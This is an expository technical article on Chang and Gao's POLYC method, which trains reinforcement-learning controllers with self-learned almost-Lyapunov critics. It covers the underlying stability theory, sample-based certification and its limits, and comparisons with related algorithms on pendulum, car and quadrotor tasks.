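# Chang and Gao's almost Lyapunov critics: learning stabilizing control without a full proof

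## From proved stability to reinforcement learning

A controller stabilizes a machine if it brings the machine back to a chosen state after a disturbance and keeps it there. Engineers prove stability with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every path the machine can take. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to control a system by trial and error, normally produces controllers without such a proof. Ya-Chien Chang and Sicun Gao of the University of California, San Diego, tried to narrow that gap in *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics* (2021). They had the learning agent fit its own Lyapunov-like function and penalized actions that made the function rise.

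Chang and Gao's 2021 algorithm needs no equations for the system, but it gives up the proof of stability. Their 2019 method ended with a guarantee for every state in a region, except those in a small ball around the target. The 2021 method checks the learned function only at sampled states.

### Stability and how to certify it

The standard example is the inverted pendulum, a rod hinged at its lower end that a motor must hold upright. Two numbers make up its state x: the angle θ from the vertical and the angular velocity θ̇. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, a survey of the field, give its equation of motion as

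θ̈ = (g/L) sin θ − (b/mL²) θ̇ + u/(mL²),

where m is the mass, L the length, b the damping, g the acceleration due to gravity and u the torque from the motor. The first term tips the rod further over the more it leans. A controller is a rule that picks u from the current state, and once someone fixes the rule, the state alone determines what happens next.

The origin, x = 0, is the state in which the rod is upright and motionless. The system is stable there if, for any distance ε, there is a distance δ such that every motion starting within δ of the origin stays within ε of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if those motions also converge to the origin. A rod that sways forever within one degree of the vertical can be stable, but it is not asymptotically stable.

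Checking this directly would mean following infinitely many motions for an infinite time. A Lyapunov function V replaces that task with conditions on single states: V(0) = 0, and at every other state V(x) > 0 and L_f V(x) < 0. The last quantity is the Lie derivative, the rate at which V changes as the system moves. For the pendulum it is

L_f V = (∂V/∂θ) θ̇ + (∂V/∂θ̇) θ̈.

Nobody has to solve the equation of motion to evaluate this, but somebody has to know it, because θ̈ appears in the formula.

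V is like a bowl with the upright position at the bottom. The states where V is at most some value c fill the bowl to a certain height. Since V only decreases as the pendulum moves, the pendulum can never leave this region once inside, which makes the region a forward invariant set. The pendulum also keeps descending towards the bottom, so the region belongs to the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system converges to the target. Both properties hold only if the region lies wholly inside the domain where the conditions hold, because the conditions don't restrict the pendulum's motion outside that domain.

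Dawson and colleagues call functions of this kind certificates. Their properties, once verified, imply stability or safety. The theory is more than a century old, but for most of that time nobody had a general way to find the functions. One common approach, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), linearizes the dynamics near the target and computes a linear controller, so its guarantee covers only a small neighbourhood. Sum-of-squares methods search for polynomial certificates by convex optimization, but they need polynomial dynamics and scale poorly with the number of state variables.

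### Neural Lyapunov Control

In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019) used a neural network as the Lyapunov function instead. Their procedure alternates between a learner, which proposes a controller and a function V, and a falsifier, which tries to refute the proposal.

The learner represents V as a network with smooth (tanh) activation functions, so that the Lie derivative exists everywhere. V starts from random weights. The controller starts from the LQR solution, because gradient descent rarely finds a good one from a random start, and in practice it almost always stays linear. The learner then draws N states x₁, …, x_N and minimizes the Lyapunov risk:

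(1/N) Σ [ max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, L_f V(xᵢ)) ] + V(0)².

Each term is zero where its condition holds and grows with the size of the violation. Gradient descent adjusts V and the controller together. An optional extra term regulates how quickly V increases with distance from the origin, to enlarge the certified region of attraction.

A true Lyapunov function has zero risk. The converse fails, since a function can satisfy the conditions at every sampled state and break them in between, and Dawson and colleagues accordingly count zero loss on samples as statistical evidence only. The falsifier has to cover the states in between. It hands the following formula to dReal, a solver for logical constraints over the real numbers whose development Gao leads:

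Φ_ε(x): Σ xᵢ² ≥ ε, and either V(x) ≤ 0 or L_f V(x) ≥ 0.

dReal searches the domain, excluding a small ball around the origin, for a state where V is not positive or does not fall. If dReal returns such a state, the loop adds it to the training set and resumes learning. If dReal reports that none exists, the conditions hold throughout the domain outside the ball, and the loop ends.

The solver can give that second answer only because it allows a small numerical error in the first. No algorithm can exactly decide every formula that contains the sine function, so Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, relaxed the question. For any chosen δ > 0, their procedures report either that a formula has no solution or that a version of it loosened by δ has one. (The loosened version of x = 0, for instance, is |x| ≤ δ.) A report of no solution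 is exact, but a reported solution may be a false alarm, which in the 2019 loop only adds one more training sample. Chang and colleagues set δ to 0.01.

Gao, Avigad and Clarke prove that such a procedure exists by laying a grid over the bounded domain, fine enough that no function in the formula changes by more than a fraction of δ between neighbouring points. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. Practical solvers prune the space far more efficiently, but the worst case remains hard.

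The excluded ball is there for a similar reason. V and its Lie derivative are both zero at the target, so any numerical tolerance produces false alarms close to it. Chang and colleagues used ε = 0.25 during training, then verified again with smaller values, 0.04 for the pendulum and 0.01 for their other examples. They describe disturbances inside the ball as "physically insignificant". That seems generous for the pendulum, because the formula bounds the squared distance. An ε of 0.04 therefore means a radius of 0.2, and a motionless rod 0.2 radians from the vertical leans by about 11 degrees. The solver's answer alone shows only that the pendulum ends up in a neighbourhood of the upright position, and convergence to the exact point needs a separate argument. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023) later supplied one for its own setting, using a standard quadratic analysis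 near the origin.

For the pendulum, dReal verified the learned function on the whole domain of radius 6 outside that ball. The sum-of-squares method gave an elliptical region of attraction with diameters of 1.75 and 1.2, and LQR gave one with diameters of 6 and 0.1. Chang and colleagues report that their own region of attraction is about three times the size of the LQR one. They also report that the sum-of-squares function passed the solver's complete check, but that many motions starting inside its region escape. These cannot both be true of the same region under the same controller, because motions that start inside a verified region of this kind stay inside it.

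Their other examples were a wheeled vehicle following a path, a ducted fan hovering, and a jointed robot keeping its balance. The falsification step took roughly 760 times as long for the balancing robot as for the pendulum. For the fan and the robot, the researchers relaxed the conditions slightly after learning had converged, to avoid numerical problems in dReal, so those two results are proofs of a slightly weaker statement. The robot in the 2019 proceedings has three links, but a revised text of the same paper (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) reports a certified function for two links, with identical running times.

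### What a model-free agent lacks

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action, and receives the next state and a number called the reward. Its policy, here a neural network, assigns probabilities to the actions in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Many algorithms also train a second network, called a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given state. The algorithm uses the critic to compute an advantage for each action, an estimate of how much better that action is than the policy's average in that state. Training then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely.

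Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm Chang and Gao build on, works this way and limits how far each update can move the policy. It learns from data the current policy has just produced. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which they use for comparison, also reuses older data. Both are model-free, meaning they learn from observed transitions without using the system's equations.

The 2019 loop cannot run in this setting because both its solver and its learner need the equations of motion. The solver's formula contains the Lie derivative L_f V, which depends on those equations, so a model-free agent cannot construct the formula. The learner also computes the Lie derivative from the equations when it adjusts the controller. As Dawson and colleagues note, an agent that has only transitions must estimate the Lie derivative from observed trajectories. This gives it values at the states it has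 visited but no certainty about the others.

When a system's equations are unknown, one option is to learn them first. Liu's *Neural Lyapunov Control with Stability Guarantees* describes a framework with one network for the unknown dynamics and another for the Lyapunov function and controller, followed by a solver check. The result depends on how closely the learned model matches the real system.

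Even if the equations were known, the size of the networks would be an obstacle. The networks that dReal handled in 2019 were small and the controllers nearly all linear, whereas deep reinforcement learning uses larger networks, including for the policy. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Nonlinear Systems with Unstructured Uncertainties* (2023) reports that dReal's limit on the number of parameters forced a simplified setting. *LyZNet* (2024), which presents a verification tool of this type, describes solver checks as often slow, especially in high dimensions. In Mobility Engineering's *Creating and Verifying Stable AI-Controlled Systems in a Rigorous, Flexible Way*, Gao commented on another group's work and called scalability "the key bottleneck" in the rigorous use of neural Lyapunov functions.

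### Gao's account of the step

Gao studied logic for his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon before turning to control. In *Descriptive Control Theory*, Gao (2014) wrote, "To engineer a system is, ideally, to prove a theorem," and proposed a research programme in which control problems are expressed as logical formulas and given to solvers. A design problem usually becomes a formula stating that there exists some design such that, for all states, a condition holds. In *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*, Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018) built solvers for such formulas, using counterexamples to guide the search much as the 2019 loop does.

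Gao, in *Correct-by-Learning Methods for Reliable Control*, a talk at the High Confidence Software and Systems conference (HCSS), used the same form to explain how his group moved from the 2019 method to the 2021 one. He gave the talk on Monday 16 May 2022. HCSS's *Program Agenda* lists it among that Monday's short talks, and the call for presentations from HCSS supplies the year. His slides write the problem as

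∃V ∃g ∀x Φ_f(V, g, x),

that is, there exist a certificate V and a controller g such that the required conditions hold for all states x of the system f. Finding V and g calls for expressive networks and good optimization. Checking them for all x calls for scalable certification. In 2019 learning did the first job and dReal the second, and Gao remarks that dReal often copes better with reasonably small tanh networks than with polynomials.

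Gao says that success made the group "more bold". They moved to model-free learning, built the Lyapunov function into policy optimization, and certified by sampling. All three changes came together in the 2021 paper, and only the last affects the "for all" half of the formula. Gao presents the move to sampling as a deliberate change of standard, arguing in the talk's abstract that formal methods need to shift from "all-or-nothing guarantees" to quantitative analysis that measures risk, because real systems are nonlinear and uncertain. He still aimed for rigour. His slides list scaling to higher dimensions with rigorous certification among the open problems, and the summary of his National Science Foundation grant for 2021 to 2026, CPS-VO's *Career*, identifies the lack of formal assurance as the main obstacle to wider use of autonomous systems.

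Chang and Gao open the 2021 paper with three questions. The first is how far an agent can supervise itself towards certifiable stability, where earlier work had relied on guidance from control theory. The second is whether it can become stable without restricting how engineers design the reward, since rewards often concern something else, such as speed. The third is whether learning can support claims about regions of attraction and forward invariance in the standard sense of control theory. Chang and Gao aim to answer yes to the last two. Earlier methods typically guaranteed only that the expected violation of some constraint would shrink in the long run, which is little help in predicting what a particular controller will do once it is running.

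## How the agent learns a Lyapunov critic and trains against it

Chang and Gao call their algorithm Policy Optimization with Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics, or POLYC. It adds one network to PPO, a Lyapunov critic V that maps a state to a single number. POLYC trains V to behave like a Lyapunov function for the machine under its current policy. It also adds two steps to the PPO loop, one that updates V and one that lowers the advantage of actions that made V rise.

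### One round of training

The agent first runs its current policy for a number of steps and stores every transition, which consists of a state s, the action a, the reward and the next state s′.

Without the equations of motion, POLYC estimates the Lie derivative from two consecutive states, Δt apart:

L V(s) ≈ (V(s′) − V(s)) / Δt.

The estimate approaches the true Lie derivative as Δt shrinks, and it holds only for the action the agent took in that state.

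The agent then updates the critic. The loss is the Lyapunov risk of Chang and colleagues, with the estimate in place of the exact derivative:

(1/N) Σ [ max(0, −V(sᵢ)) + max(0, (V(sᵢ′) − V(sᵢ))/Δt) ] + V(0)².

The reward appears nowhere in it. Gradient descent on this loss changes V and leaves the policy alone.

Next comes the policy. For each stored transition the agent computes the usual advantage Â from the rewards and mixes in a penalty:

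Â_β = (1 − β) Â + β min(0, −(V(s′) − V(s))/Δt).

The weight β lies between 0 and 1. Suppose V(s) = 0.50, V(s′) = 0.52, Δt = 0.05, Â = 1.0 and β = 0.5. The Lie derivative is 0.02/0.05 = +0.4, and the mixed advantage is 0.5 × 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. If V had fallen to 0.48 instead, the Lie derivative would be −0.4, the penalty would be zero and the mixed advantage would be 0.5. Once V is falling, making it fall faster does not increase the mixed advantage.

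Both numbers are positive, so training makes both actions more likely, the second more strongly. In this example the mixed advantage turns negative only when V(s′) exceeds 0.55. The Lyapunov condition is therefore a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh. Chang and Gao also tried adjusting β during training, like a Lagrange multiplier (a weight that grows while a constraint is violated), and saw little difference. *LC-SAC* (2026) reports a much larger difference for a related method built on SAC. On quadrotor dynamics, adding a Lyapunov penalty to the reward overwhelmed the task objective and destabilized learning. Enforcing a constraint with a multiplier worked, although average reward was modestly lower on aggressive tracking tasks.

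With the mixed advantages in hand, the agent takes ordinary PPO steps. It compares the new probability of each stored action with the old one, as a ratio r, and maximizes the average of

min( r Â_β, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_β ).

The clipping removes any incentive to push r outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, which keeps each update small. The agent also refits its reward critic, then begins the next round.

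The rounds have to repeat because V describes the machine under a particular policy. After a policy update, the same state leads to a different next state, so V may rise along the new trajectories even if it fell along the old ones. Chang and Gao do not prove that alternating between critic and policy updates converges.

### The flat function

The flat function V = 0 is useless as a critic, but it achieves zero risk in training because it is never negative, never rises, and equals zero at the target. Its penalty on actions also vanishes, which leaves plain PPO with every advantage multiplied by 1 − β. The Lyapunov conditions are strict inequalities, but the risk does not penalize equality, so zero risk would not establish a Lyapunov function even if someone could confirm it at every state. In the 2019 loop, dReal would have rejected the flat function immediately because its formula searches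 for states where V ≤ 0, but POLYC has no such step.

Nearly flat functions cause similar trouble. Halving V everywhere halves the first two terms of the risk and quarters the last, so shrinking V always lowers the risk while any violation remains. Shrinking V also weakens the penalty on the policy, because the penalty depends on the scale of V and nothing in the risk fixes that scale. If V were ten times larger in the worked example, its landscape would have the same shape, but the Lie derivative would be +4 and the mixed advantage −1.5, so training would now discourage the action.

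In practice, the learned function has collapsed toward zero in a close relative of POLYC. Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) introduced this method in *Model-free Neural Lyapunov Control for Safe Robot Navigation*. They used stored data to train V on the same risk, along with a second network that predicts V(s′) from the state and action, and trained the policy to raise the expected reward and lower that prediction. In their navigation tasks, where a planner supplied waypoints, robots reached their goals more often and with fewer safety violations than under other constrained learning methods. In *A Policy Optimization Method Towards Optimal-time Stability*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2023) ran the method on ten different control tasks and found that the learned function dropped close to zero early in training, where it gave the policy little guidance. The method still achieved the lowest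 cost of any tested on two of the ten, so a controller can perform well despite a vanishing critic if the ordinary objective is enough to train it.

The critics that Chang and Gao plot for POLYC do have visible slopes, so those runs did not collapse.

### The contrast with LAC

The idea of a Lyapunov critic came from Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Control With Stability Guarantee*. Their algorithm, Lyapunov-based Actor-Critic (LAC), ties the critic to a cost that measures distance from the target. Its critic L(s, a) is a sum of squared network outputs, so it cannot be negative. Training fits it either to the discounted sum of all future costs or to the sum over a fixed number of steps. The policy must then satisfy one inequality on average over the data:

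average of [ L(s′, a′) − L(s, a) ] ≤ −α₃ × average cost,

where a′ is the current policy's action in s′ and α₃ is a positive constant. A Lagrange multiplier enforces it.

Han and colleagues prove that a system meeting this kind of condition is "stable in mean cost", meaning that the expected cost goes to zero from every starting state in some region. The theorem averages over infinitely long runs, which weakens the result. Over a run of N steps, the changes in L add up to its final value minus its initial value, and dividing by N sends the initial value's contribution to zero. Since L is never negative, the average change cannot be below zero in the limit. The condition can then hold only if the long-run cost is already zero, so the theorem comes close to assuming its conclusion. With finite data, the inequality is a useful training signal, but satisfying it does not certify the controller.

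Chang and Gao dropped the link between the critic and the cost. POLYC's critic is a generic network with random initial weights, and nothing in its architecture keeps it positive. They argue that this freedom lets the agent find functions that enforce stability better. It also lets an engineer choose a reward unrelated to stability. However, it allows the flat solution, which LAC largely avoids because its critic is trained to predict a cost that is positive away from the target.

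### Control results

Chang and Gao compared POLYC (labelled LY in their plots) with LAC, SAC and PPO in simulation. In their sample trajectories for the inverted pendulum, POLYC and LAC bring the rod upright without letting it fall, while under SAC and PPO it first swings down through the bottom and comes up on the other side.

The quadrotor is a harder test because its state has twelve variables (position, velocity, three rotation angles and their rates) and the policy must set the speeds of four rotors. According to Chang and Gao, policy-gradient methods usually need to imitate demonstrations before they can learn this task. POLYC learned to follow a horizontal path, while LAC failed to produce a working controller.

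For the car, the policy chooses acceleration and steering from the target speed, the current speed, the heading error and the distance to the path. All the methods learned to follow the training path, so that path alone could not distinguish them. POLYC also tracked well on a path absent from training, and this result bears most directly on Chang and Gao's argument. They attribute it to the region of attraction of POLYC's critic, which they estimate by sampling. LAC's critic showed no such region. However, the evidence for this explanation is only correlational, because they did not vary the critic while holding everything else fixed.

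Because the Lyapunov critic is independent of the reward, POLYC can also be used on tasks that do not reward stabilization, such as making Walker and Hopper, two simulated legged robots, move forward as fast as possible. LAC does not apply to these tasks because it needs a stabilization cost. Chang and Gao trained the Lyapunov critic only on keeping the joint angles near an upright posture. Over five random seeds, POLYC typically learned faster than PPO and about as fast as SAC. All three reached high rewards, and Chang and Gao judge POLYC's posture and gait to be better.

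Most of this evidence is in plots. The learning curves for Walker and Hopper cover several seeds, but the pendulum, quadrotor and car results are example trajectories, without success rates over many starting states. None of the experiments used a physical robot.

### Learning from old data

Chang and Gao acknowledge that POLYC uses data inefficiently because the critic must learn from the current policy's behaviour. A stored transition records where the old policy's action led. If the new policy would act differently in that state, an agent without a model cannot work out the new next state, so it cannot recompute the Lie derivative. (Their pseudocode nevertheless creates the data buffer once and shows no step that empties it.) They suggest importance sampling, which reweights old data by how likely the new policy would be to take the same actions, but leave it for later work.

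Gill and Constantiescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, took another route, borrowed from LAC. They made the critic a function L(s, a) of state and action, and estimated its rate of change as

(L(s′, π(s′)) − L(s, a)) / Δt,

where π(s′) is the action the current policy would take in s′. The fact that action a in state s led to s′ remains true whichever policy is in charge. Only the last action depends on the policy, and the agent can recompute that at any time. Old transitions therefore become usable.

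Chang and Gao also changed the penalty on the rate of change from max(0, rate) to max(0, rate + μ), where μ > 0 is a minimum rate of decrease. They introduce μ to control how strongly the critic influences the policy, but it also rules out the flat solution, because a flat function now incurs a loss of μ on every sample. It also fixes the function's scale. However, the loss can never reach zero everywhere, because L is already at its minimum at the target and cannot fall further. They therefore train with μ and check the finished function without it.

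Gill and Constantiescu built two algorithms on this critic, LSAC from SAC and LPPO from PPO, and compared them with POLYC over ten seeds. On the pendulum, LSAC reached the highest reward in the fewest steps. POLYC also held the rod near upright, but with more noise, and its critic rose at many more points along the simulated trajectories than LSAC's did. LSAC may have learned faster partly because SAC reuses data, with or without a Lyapunov critic. Gill and Constantiescu note that the motor is too weak to lift the rod directly from some starting positions. Chang and Gao's pendulum comparison, in which falling counts against a controller, therefore depends on which starting states they plotted.

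On a simulated quadrotor, POLYC matched LPPO's best reward but took longer to reach it, and plain PPO ended slightly lower. POLYC followed the reference path accurately until the very end of the episode. Comparing POLYC with LPPO is fairer because both extend PPO. But LPPO discards its data after each round, so the comparison does not test the reuse of old data, and LPPO's faster learning must come from something else, such as μ or the new form of the critic.

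Gill and Constantiescu tuned μ and the penalty weight by hand and tested the method only in simulation. They did not analyse the bias that old data might introduce, and they say the method "currently lacks theoretical support".

### Tests by other groups

Wang and colleagues included POLYC among the baselines for their own algorithm, Adaptive Lyapunov-based Actor-Critic (ALAC). Their complaint about LAC is that it asks only for convergence eventually. "Optimal-time stability", their alternative, also asks for the smallest discounted total cost, which favours getting to the target quickly, although the cheapest route need not be the fastest. ALAC keeps a cost-based critic L and requires, on average,

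L(s′) − L(s) ≤ −k [ L(s) − λ L(s′) ].

As the policy comes to satisfy this condition, the algorithm tightens it by raising k towards 1 and lowering λ towards 0. At k = 1 and λ = 0, the condition would require L to be zero after a single step.

Over ten tasks and five seeds, POLYC had a higher cost than ALAC on all ten tasks and a higher cost than LAC on eight, yet it rarely violated its own Lyapunov condition on any task. A nearly flat critic would produce this combination, since a function that hardly changes has little room to violate the condition. However, Wang and colleagues report a collapse only for the method of Xiong and colleagues, and POLYC had other disadvantages. Each task allowed at most a million steps, which favours methods that reuse data, and all ten used a stabilization or tracking cost, so POLYC's independence from the reward brought no benefit.

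Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *MSACL*, give the most detailed numbers. Multi-Step Actor-Critic Learning with Lyapunov Certificates extends SAC and uses the importance sampling that Chang and Gao had proposed. Unlike POLYC, it uses a loss that keeps V between one and two times the squared distance to the target, which excludes the flat function. The loss also pushes V to decrease at an exponential rate over sequences of up to 20 steps. Where the state did not approach the target fast enough, the loss instead pushes V to decrease less. Zhang and colleagues state that the method has no formal stability guarantee.

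Chang and Gao trained each algorithm with five seeds, kept the best policy, and ran it from 100 fixed starting states. The table gives the share of runs that came within 0.2 of the target.

| Task | PPO | POLYC | SAC | LAC | MSACL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum (harder version) | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Ducted fan | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
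| Two-link robot | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Car tracking | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Quadrotor tracking | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Comparing the first two columns comes closest to isolating the Lyapunov critic's effect, because POLYC is PPO plus that critic. POLYC does at least as well as PPO on every task and much better on the pendulum. It does far better than LAC on the car but worse on three other tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested only MSACL on unseen paths, so they did not recheck POLYC's generalization.

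The quadrotor results reverse what Chang and Gao found, though LAC's perfect score overstates its performance. Its quadrotor took 472 steps on average to come within 0.2 of the reference, then stayed there for only about 21 steps. Only MSACL came within 0.1. It failed this task completely when it used sequences of five steps, and it needed sequences of 15 or more steps to come within 0.01. Zhang and colleagues argue that the single-step conditions of earlier methods give the policy too little information about the longer run.

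The tasks also differ, since Zhang and colleagues trained on a helical path and Chang and Gao on a horizontal one. Gill and Constantiescu got good quadrotor results from POLYC. Their policy commanded total thrust and rotation rates, which they say perform better than motor-thrust commands, and they normalized the states and rewards. Plain PPO also worked in their setup, but it failed in Zhang and colleagues' setup. On the quadrotor, at least, POLYC seems to improve the controller only when plain PPO already learns the task.

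## What the almost Lyapunov conditions prove and what samples can check

Success rates describe only the tested starting states. Chang and Gao also wanted to make a claim about every starting state in a region, so they relied on a theorem that allows some violations of the Lyapunov conditions. Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky (2020) proved in *Almost Lyapunov functions for nonlinear systems* that a system still settles near its target even if V rises in some places, provided each place is small enough.

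### The theorem

The theorem concerns a system ẋ = f(x) with n state variables, whose motion depends only on its current state. A machine under a fixed controller is an example. V is smooth, zero at the target and positive everywhere else. The theorem applies to a band between two level sets of V, like a ring partway up the side of the bowl:

D = {x : c₁ ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂}, with 0 < c₁ < c₂.

The user picks a decay rate a > 0. The violation set Ω contains the states in the band where V fails to fall at that rate:

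Ω = {x in D : L_f V(x) ≥ −a V(x)}.

V may still be falling in much of Ω, but too slowly. The theorem also requires that the fastest rise of V in the band be less than ac₁ and that f(x) be nonzero throughout the band, so the system has no rest point there.

Under these conditions there are positive constants ε̄, g and h with the following property. Suppose every connected piece of Ω has volume at most ε, for some ε below ε̄. Then a trajectory that starts in the band with V < c₂ − hε^(1/n) − gε never rises above V = c₂, and after some time T it satisfies

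V(x(t)) ≤ c₁ + hε^(1/n) + gε

for good. The limit applies to each piece separately, so Ω may have many pieces.

The term gε allows for a temporary rise in V. The term hε^(1/n) is a buffer that keeps the argument away from the edges of the band. It equals the steepest slope of V in the band, M₁, times the radius of a ball with volume ε.

The conclusion is weaker than asymptotic stability because the trajectory ends up in a region around the target and may never converge to the target. Liu and colleagues prove convergence by applying the theorem in smaller and smaller bands, but the volume where the conditions may fail must then shrink at least as fast as the nth power of the distance to the target, where n is the number of state variables. With 12 state variables, halving the distance divides that volume by at least 4,000.

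### Why a small violation does no lasting harm

Liu and colleagues bound the change in L_f V per unit distance by a constant α, which they compute from the sizes and slopes of f and V. If V is rising at some state on the trajectory, L_f V must therefore exceed −aV throughout a ball of some radius γ around that state, so the whole ball lies inside Ω.

As the state moves on, a disc of radius γ at right angles to its path sweeps out a tube, which also lies inside Ω. The tube's volume is the area of the disc times the length of the path. Since no piece of Ω has a volume above ε, the path through it must be short. The system has no rest point in the band, so it always moves at some minimum speed L₀ or faster, and a short path takes a short time:

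time in the bad region ≤ ε / (L₀ × area of the disc).

This calculation fails if the tube overlaps itself, because a trajectory circling in a tiny space could travel a long way without sweeping out new volume. The minimum speed also helps prevent this by limiting how sharply the path can bend.

The last step shows that a short stay in a bad region cannot raise V overall. V is falling when the trajectory enters the region and when it leaves. L_f V takes time to rise from a negative value to a positive one and come back down, and V keeps falling for part of that time. If the stay is short enough, V falls more than it rises. V can have a net increase only if the trajectory starts inside a bad region or has not yet left one, and gε bounds that increase.

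### An example in the plane

Liu and colleagues construct a system that spirals steadily into the origin, except in a disc of radius 0.01 centred 0.8 from the origin, where they weaken the inward pull and reverse it at the centre. V is the squared distance from the origin, the band runs from distance 0.7 to distance 1, and a = 2. (Strictly, a must be slightly below 2, because V falls at exactly the rate 2V outside the disc and equality counts as a violation.)

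The disc has an area of 3.14 × 10⁻⁴. The limit ε̄ is the smaller of two bounds: 3.86 × 10⁻⁴, which keeps the tube from overlapping itself, and 3.95 × 10⁻⁴, which ensures that V falls overall. The disc's area is below both bounds, so the theorem applies. The published example sets ε̄ to the larger bound, although by definition it should be the smaller.

The example also departs from the theorem's formula for the buffer. M₁ is 2 and the disc's radius is 0.01, so the buffer should be 0.02, but Liu and colleagues use a different expression that gives 0.0042. With the corrected buffer, the theorem guarantees that trajectories come within about 0.715 of the origin, rather than the published 0.704. The trajectories actually converge to the origin, because the system is a stable spiral inside the band.

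Liu and colleagues rightly call their limit "rather conservative". V rises only within about 0.0001 of the disc's centre, yet the disc takes up four fifths of the allowed area. This is because the tube's radius, 0.0021, is only a fifth of the disc's.

In 2019 Liu and Liberzon, in *On Almost Lyapunov Functions for Systems with Inputs*, replaced the limit on the bad region's volume with a limit on the time a trajectory can spend in it. In a similar example, this allowed a disc of radius 0.1, with a hundred times the area of the earlier one and a much stronger outward push. A trajectory stays in that disc for at most about 0.125 time units, below the limit of 0.131. They got the 0.125 from the spiral's known rotation speed, and they say there is no systematic way to find this time for other systems.

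### How Chang and Gao use it

Chang and Gao lay a grid over the state space and estimate L_f V at the centre of each cell from two consecutive states. Cells where the estimate is not below −aV form the violation set. They then look for a level set of the critic in which those cells are few and scattered.

This test is stricter than the loss that trains the critic. The loss only penalizes increases in V, so a critic can minimize it perfectly and still decrease too slowly for the theorem to apply. The test also rejects the flat function V = 0, for which L_f V and −aV are both zero, and multiplying V by a positive constant does not change the result.

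For the inverted pendulum, Chang and Gao compare four candidate functions:

| Candidate V | Controller | Result of the grid check |
|---|---|---|
| POLYC's critic | POLYC | A level set with a few violating cells near the centre |
| LAC's critic | LAC | Conditions hold over a wider area, with more violations near the origin |
| Function fitted after training | PPO | Many violations and no usable region |
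| Quadratic function from LQR | POLYC | Fails the conditions |

The two rows for the POLYC controller give the clearest comparison, because only the function differs. The quadratic function fails on this controller and the learned one succeeds, so the flexibility of a neural network helps here.

Chang and Gao conclude from the PPO result that stability is hard to enforce without a Lyapunov critic, but a failed search for V does not show that a controller is unstable. For example, LAC's level sets are so large that an invariant one is hard to find within the domain, yet its controller stabilized the pendulum in every sampled trajectory. Chang and Gao suggest that a better function for certifying the controller may exist.

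Chang and Gao plot POLYC's critic for the quadrotor and the car, and for each they mark a level set in which they report validating the almost Lyapunov conditions. They say the quadrotor's level set "certifies stable behavior", and they attribute the car's good tracking of an unseen path to its level set.

The car's heading error changes partly with how sharply the path bends ahead, and this curvature is not one of the car's four state variables. On a winding path, the motion therefore depends on more than the current state, so the theorem does not cover it. The curvature acts as an outside input, the case that Liu and Liberzon treat in their 2019 extension. A region of attraction found on one path may not hold on another.

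### The missing condition

Chang and Gao's restatement of the theorem leaves out the requirement that the band contain no rest point, which Liu and colleagues call "crucial". A trajectory that starts at a second rest point stays there, no matter how small the violation set around it is. A pendulum under a neural controller could easily have such a point, since it can rest at any angle where the motor's torque balances gravity.

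In principle, a theorem can do without the omitted condition, because a low enough volume limit would exclude rest points automatically. L_f V is zero at a rest point and cannot change abruptly, so the violation set around that point must have a certain minimum size. A theorem that Liberzon, Ying and Zharnitsky published in 2014 has no such condition, but its limit is so low that the researchers could not find an example in which V rises anywhere and the theorem still applies. The 2020 limit is useful because it depends on the minimum speed, and it drops to zero if the band contains a rest point. Anyone who uses it has to establish that minimum speed, and Chang and Gao describe no check of it.

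According to the restatement, trajectories also stay within the band forever. This matches the theorem's preprint, Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky's *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems* (2018), but the journal version states only that V stays at or below c₂. The change is necessary because a trajectory leaves through the bottom of the band on its way to the target.

### What a grid can establish

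A sample at the centre of a cell says nothing about the rest of the cell unless one knows how fast L_f V can change. If every state in the cell lies within distance r of the centre x, the whole cell is free of violations when

L_f V(x) + a V(x) < −(α + a M₁) r.

Chang and Gao say that the Lipschitz constant of the Lie derivative, whose role α plays here, should determine the grid spacing. This is the right principle, but α depends on the slopes of f, which a model-free agent does not know. They do not report this constant, the number of cells, the volume limit, or the values of a, c₁ and c₂, so readers cannot tell from the paper whether the violating cells are small enough. For example, violations below c₁ would be harmless, but without its value readers cannot tell whether the violations near the pendulum's target are below it.

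An agent could estimate the constant from its samples, but the largest slope it observes may be far below the true maximum. In the planar example, a 100-by-100 grid over the square from −1 to 1 misses the bad disc completely, because the disc's radius is 0.01 and the four cell centres nearest to its middle are 0.014 away. An agent sampling at the cell centres would find no violations and would estimate that f changes by at most 2.2 per unit distance, when the true maximum is 90.8.

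With the true constants and a decay rate of a = 1, verifying the healthy part of the band requires cells about 0.0037 wide, or roughly 120,000 of them. That is manageable for two variables. But the estimate of L_f V adds a separate error because it averages the rate over a time step. Guaranteeing that this error stays below 0.1 in the planar example would require a step shorter than 0.0005 time units.

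A grid with 100 points per axis has 10⁴ cells for the pendulum, 10⁸ for the car and 10²⁴ for the quadrotor. At a billion cells per second, checking the quadrotor's grid would take about 30 million years, so Chang and Gao cannot have validated the quadrotor on such a grid over all twelve variables. A two-dimensional plot can show only a slice, and they do not say how they set the remaining variables.

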